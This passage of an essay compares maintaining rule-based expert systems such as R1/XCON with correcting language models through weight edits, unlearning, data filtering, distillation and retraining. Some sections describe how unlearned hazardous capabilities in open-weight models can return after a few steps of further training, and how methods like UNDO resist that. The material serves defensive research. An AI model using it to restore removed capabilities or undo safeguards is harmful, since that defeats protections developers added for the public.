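A developer who stopped at 50 edits would have seen little sign of trouble. The order of the edits also mattered. With five changes per passage, perplexity rose by 1.5 in the best order and by 108 in the worst. The low recovery figures at 100 edits are less impressive than they look, because a model that has lost much of its general ability will also be worse at reciting Austen.

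The method's advantage also did not carry over to other models. REVS left fewer passages recoverable in all three of the other models that Hakimi and colleagues tested. They state that their tests show the models reproduce less of the text, but do not establish that the information is gone. A model that no longer reproduces a passage word for word might still paraphrase it.

### Can anyone prove that knowledge is gone?

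In a rule base with a finite set of facts, a maintainer can prove that the system cannot derive a given conclusion. A program lists every rule that could produce the conclusion and every way of satisfying each rule's conditions, working backwards until it reaches stored facts or runs out of rules. If no path ends in stored facts, the proof is complete. The search may be slow for a large rule base. The proof also covers only what the system can derive, so a receptionist who knows what the Tuesday clinic treats could still draw the conclusion.

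With a network, a developer can only ask questions and count the answers that reveal the deleted knowledge. If 1,000 random questions produce no leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such questions would produce one. This estimate does not cover kinds of questions the developer did not sample, and a person trying to extract a secret will not choose questions at random.

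Inspecting the weights also cannot show whether a record's influence has been removed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on the average effect of a few examples, and different examples can have the same average. If one record would change a weight by 2 and another by 4, the average is 3, the same as for two records that would each change it by 3. A company could therefore keep its model unchanged and produce a plausible training log in which other data led to the same weights.

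Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights whether a company has deleted a record, and can check only the procedure the company followed. Their argument is convincing for a single released model. It is a weaker objection to the formal definition of unlearning, which compares all the models a procedure might produce, although an auditor who receives one model cannot observe that range. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead.

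Rule bases also make it hard to tell where knowledge came from. If a hospital had to withdraw everything based on a discredited study, a search could find every rule that reached the study's conclusions. But a rule that an expert wrote after reading the study may be identical to one based on years of treating patients. The hospital could tell them apart only if someone had recorded each rule's source when writing it.

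## When is rebuilding better than patching?

A maintainer can write new rules or train a new network from scratch instead of correcting the existing system again. McDermott's group rewrote R1, later called XCON, in 1980, and by 1987 Digital was rewriting it again.

### R1's first rewrite

A new version of the rule language prompted the first rewrite of R1. OPS5 let a rule refer to a component's properties by name, which made rules easier to write and read than in OPS4. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks. McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon instead spent about four person-months rewriting the program, because R1 had accumulated a great deal of knowledge that its design had not allowed for. Some rules repeated others, and a single general rule could have replaced some groups of rules. McDermott had also written two subtasks as ordinary program code instead of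 rules, because the experts had sworn, wrongly, that he knew everything relevant to those subtasks.

The new version had a third fewer rules and could do slightly more. McDermott's approximate figures add up as follows:

| Change | Rules |
|---|---|
| Old version | 750 |
| Removed: tests of whether R1 had achieved a goal | -100 |
| Removed: rules that fetched more facts about a component from the database | -50 |
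| Removed: duplicates, special cases of a general rule, and roundabout methods | -150 |
| Added: rules to replace the ordinary program code | +25 |
| Added: new abilities | +25 |
| New version | 500 |

Only half of the 300 rules that disappeared were clutter from piecemeal growth. The goal tests were part of the original design because McDermott had assumed that R1 would need to check its own progress. The database rules became unnecessary because OPS5 could match part of a component's description, so R1 could load the whole description once.

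McDermott was surprised by how long rewriting R1 took and by how much smaller the program became. He thought a program like R1 had to grow piece by piece, because experts revealed what they knew only when they saw its mistakes. The result would be convoluted, but once most of the knowledge was in, someone could see the general rules behind the special cases and rewrite the program around them. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite, and by December 1980 it had about 850 rules, more than it had before the first rewrite.

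The drop in the number of rules was measured, but the gain in clarity is McDermott's judgement, and he gave no figures for how long a change took before and after the rewrite. R1 took on new abilities that autumn with hardly any change to its existing rules, but McDermott said much the same about its growth in 1979, before the rewrite. Making the program tidier also could not add knowledge it lacked, and the factories kept reporting missing rules for the rest of the year.

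### RIME

*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) explains why XCON's maintainers later found it increasingly hard to make rules fire in the right order. A language like OPS5 suits tasks in which the order of steps hardly matters, but configuring a computer is a long sequence of subtasks. The maintainers could produce that sequence only indirectly, through the rules' conditions and the way the interpreter chose among the rules. They had used various tricks to do this over the years, which made the code inconsistent.

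Some rules also served more than one situation, and anyone who changed one could not be sure of its original purpose. This complaint raises a doubt about the 1980 rewrite, which had replaced groups of special rules with general ones. A general rule shortens the rule base, but its maintainer has to know every situation that depends on it.

Digital designed a new language, RIME, in which maintainers could state the structure of the task directly. It had three main features:

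- A *problem space* held all the rules for one subtask.
- A *method* set the order of steps within a problem space. A common one was to propose possible actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply what remained, and then evaluate whether to repeat the cycle or leave the subtask.
- A *template* laid down the form that each kind of rule had to take, so that maintainers could not invent their own tricks.

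Suppose a new cabinet cannot take one type of power supply. In XCON, a maintainer would have had to find the rules that chose power supplies, then work out which condition to add and whether it would change the order in which the rules fired. In RIME, the maintainer would add the restriction as an "eliminate" rule in the problem space for power supplies, and the method would determine when the rule fired.

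Neumann called RIME a partial remedy. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential to make maintenance easier while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, so the gains they described were expected. Bachant (1988) presented the RIME language as a programming method and as groundwork for a future knowledge-acquisition tool. Bachant wrote that people understood XCON's task well enough to use the program every day but not yet well enough to design such a tool, so even after years of successful patching, Digital lacked an explicit account of how the program did the job.

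Outsiders shared this diagnosis. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and blamed much of the difficulty on rules whose purpose nobody had specified. In their own system, CLASP, each rule names the operation it triggers, and separate methods describe how to carry it out in different situations. They supported this design with a simple example, which is weaker evidence than a record of changes to a working system.

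GARVAN-ES1 is better evidence that a rebuild can make maintenance easier. Its developers could add rules many times faster when they rebuilt it with ripple-down rules. This may be partly because they had a finished program to copy, with most of the medical knowledge already worked out.

### Rule bases that nobody reorganises

Ripple-down rules were designed so that no further rebuild would be needed after that one. Pathologists using Labwizard kept adding corrections quickly for years. The approach produces repetition, but this did little harm in tests.

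This is a serious objection to McDermott's view that piecemeal growth eventually calls for a rewrite, but his argument was about people who had to read the rules. A pathologist using Labwizard does not need to understand the neighbouring rules, so convoluted rules cause very little trouble. XCON's maintainers had to know what other rules did and when they fired. Repetition gave them more to read and more places to make each change.

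Many security teams still maintain by hand the rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, examined nine years of changes to two public collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 3,848 of the 6,859 rules, or 56%. About a third of rules alternated between catching more events and suppressing false alarms, without settling. The largest edits usually changed a rule's form, for example by replacing a long chain of "or" conditions with a single list. In effect, maintainers were rewriting individual rules without rebuilding the collection.

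Rewriting a rule in a new form does not remove exceptions that are no longer needed. When maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within five days, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that this figure leaves out every change that nobody reversed. It finds that exceptions written to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. People ask for an exception when a false alarm bothers them, but nobody complains when an exception hides a real attack, because no alarm goes off. A periodic review would prompt maintainers to recheck these exceptions, even without a rewrite of the whole collection.

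### Retraining and filtering

For a learned model, the most thorough rebuild is to correct the training data and train again from scratch. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) compares this with updating a rule base when medical practice changes. Developers of a learned model must find the training examples that reflect the old practice, remove them and add new ones, while maintainers of a rule base must trace the effects of a change from rule to rule. Both groups must then validate the system again.

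Finding the outdated examples may be the harder job. If doctors stop recommending a drug, a search of an expert system can find every rule that prescribes it. But a language model's training text may contain thousands of old case reports in which a doctor prescribes the drug without saying why. Deleting them all would also remove what they teach about the disease, and a model retrained on them could learn to recommend the drug again.

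Filtering the data before training can be simpler than patching when the aim is to keep a whole subject out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made the safeguards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, resistant to tampering. An attacker who retrains an ordinary "unlearned" model may only have to restore access to knowledge still in the weights, but has to teach the subject to a model that was trained without the text.

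A filter can catch only the text that its designers recognise as unwanted, and the model may still learn some of the removed knowledge from the remaining data, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. Applying a filter to a finished model's data would also mean repeating pre-training, and fixing any mistake in the filter would take another full run.

### Distilling a corrected model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. For each piece of text, the teacher gives a probability p to every possible next token and the student gives a probability q. Training usually reduces a measure of the difference between them, such as

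D = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

which is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The student learns from the teacher's answers and never receives its weights.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, to make deletion harder to reverse. They first tested an ideal case by training an existing model to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted information. A few steps of further training still brought the unwanted capability back. They then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability.

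The results differed mainly because the models started from different weights. The model in the first experiment had better answers to copy, but its starting weights already held the unwanted capability, and training could suppress that capability without removing it. The fresh student started without the capability and could learn only from the teacher's answers, which no longer included the unwanted ones.

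Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. It works in three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Copy the result and partly corrupt the copy's weights with random noise.
3. Train the corrupted copy to imitate the unlearned model from step 1.

With no noise, the copy would be identical to the unlearned model, including anything its weights still held, while enough noise would make it no better than a random start. A developer can therefore choose how much of the old model to destroy, and so how much compute to spend rebuilding it. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

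Many companies already distil their models, usually into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that these companies could add an unlearning step before distillation. The distillation itself would cost them nothing extra.

Training a new model to imitate the old one is less suitable when thousands of weight edits have damaged the old model, because the new model will learn to be incoherent too. The developer would need an undamaged model to imitate, such as the original with its corrections stored outside the weights.

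### What a rebuild keeps and what it loses

When McDermott's group rewrote R1, they made the program easier for people to read and learned more precisely what it knew. Retraining a network doesn't give its developers that understanding, though they may come to understand their training data better. The new model may be free of a subject filtered from the data or of the side effects of old edits, but its weights are as unreadable as before.

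Either kind of rebuild can undo earlier repairs. Someone tidying the thyroid rules might well delete "guaves" from the accepted spellings of Graves' disease because it looks like a typo. The program would then miss the next patient whose doctor's note was misread in the same way. Rerunning saved cases would reveal the mistake if one of them contained the misspelling.

Retraining a model puts all its earlier repairs at risk. A ROME edit is calculated for one set of weights, so a developer cannot copy it into a new model. GRACE's keys are hidden vectors from the old model, so they would be useless in the new one too. Retraining can also cause negative flips, in which correct answers that nobody meant to change become wrong.

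A developer can carry a correction over to a new model only in a form that does not depend on the old model's weights. For example, the question "Who runs the company?" and its answer, the current chief executive's name, can become a training example, an entry in an external store, or a test question. The developer should keep each correction's date and source with it, because some corrections will be out of date by the time the new model is built.

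Such a list also allows a kind of rebuild that takes less work. The developer can restore a saved copy of the original weights, drop any edits that later ones have replaced, and apply the rest as a single batch. If a company has had three new chief executives, only the latest needs an edit. Restoring the original weights removes the damage that built up from editing one fact after another, though a large batch can do damage of its own.

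### When each choice pays

How often a rebuild is worthwhile depends on how quickly patching becomes more difficult. Let R be the cost of a rebuild, c the cost of the first patch after it, and a the amount by which each patch raises the cost of the next. The total for n patches and one rebuild is then about

R + cn + an²/2

Dividing by n gives the average cost per patch, R/n + c + an/2. The first term falls as n grows and the last one rises. The average is lowest when

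n = √(2R/a)

R1's rewrite took about four person-months, or roughly 640 hours. If every new rule had made the next one 36 seconds (0.01 hours) slower to add, an invented figure, the best time for another rewrite would have been after √(2 × 640 / 0.01), or about 360 rules. By then, adding a rule would have taken 3.6 hours longer than at the start. R1 gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980 alone, so even a delay too small to notice on each rule could justify months of work. The best interval between rebuilds grows with the square root of the time a rebuild takes, so a rebuild that takes 100 times as long is worth doing a tenth as often.

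The formula also explains why ripple-down systems and XCON needed different policies. With Labwizard, a was close to zero, so a rebuild would never have saved as much work as it required. In XCON, about 3,100 rules changed every year, so a rewrite that saved an hour per change would have freed nearly two full-time maintainers. For Induct's thyroid rules, R was close to zero, so frequent rebuilding made sense.

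For a large language model, the retraining cost R can be hundreds of millions of dollars, and no ordinary list of factual corrections would justify that alone. External edits are better while the system can still reliably match them to the questions they cover. Weight edits fit the formula badly because their cost does not rise steadily. AlphaEdit, for example, worked almost perfectly for the first 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and later collapsed. A developer should therefore limit the number of weight edits to well below the point where tests on the same kind of model show a collapse, and restore the saved weights when edits reach that limit.

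Rebuilding is easier to justify if the developer is going to train a new model anyway. The only extra work is then correcting the data and running the old tests, so even a short list of fixes may be worth including. Meanwhile, patches need to last only until the new model is ready.

Suppressing an answer is sometimes not enough, however few patches a model has. A court may order a company to delete someone's records from a model, or the company may be about to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous capability. The company must then retrain without the data, distil a model that resists attempts to recover the capability, or keep the weights private.
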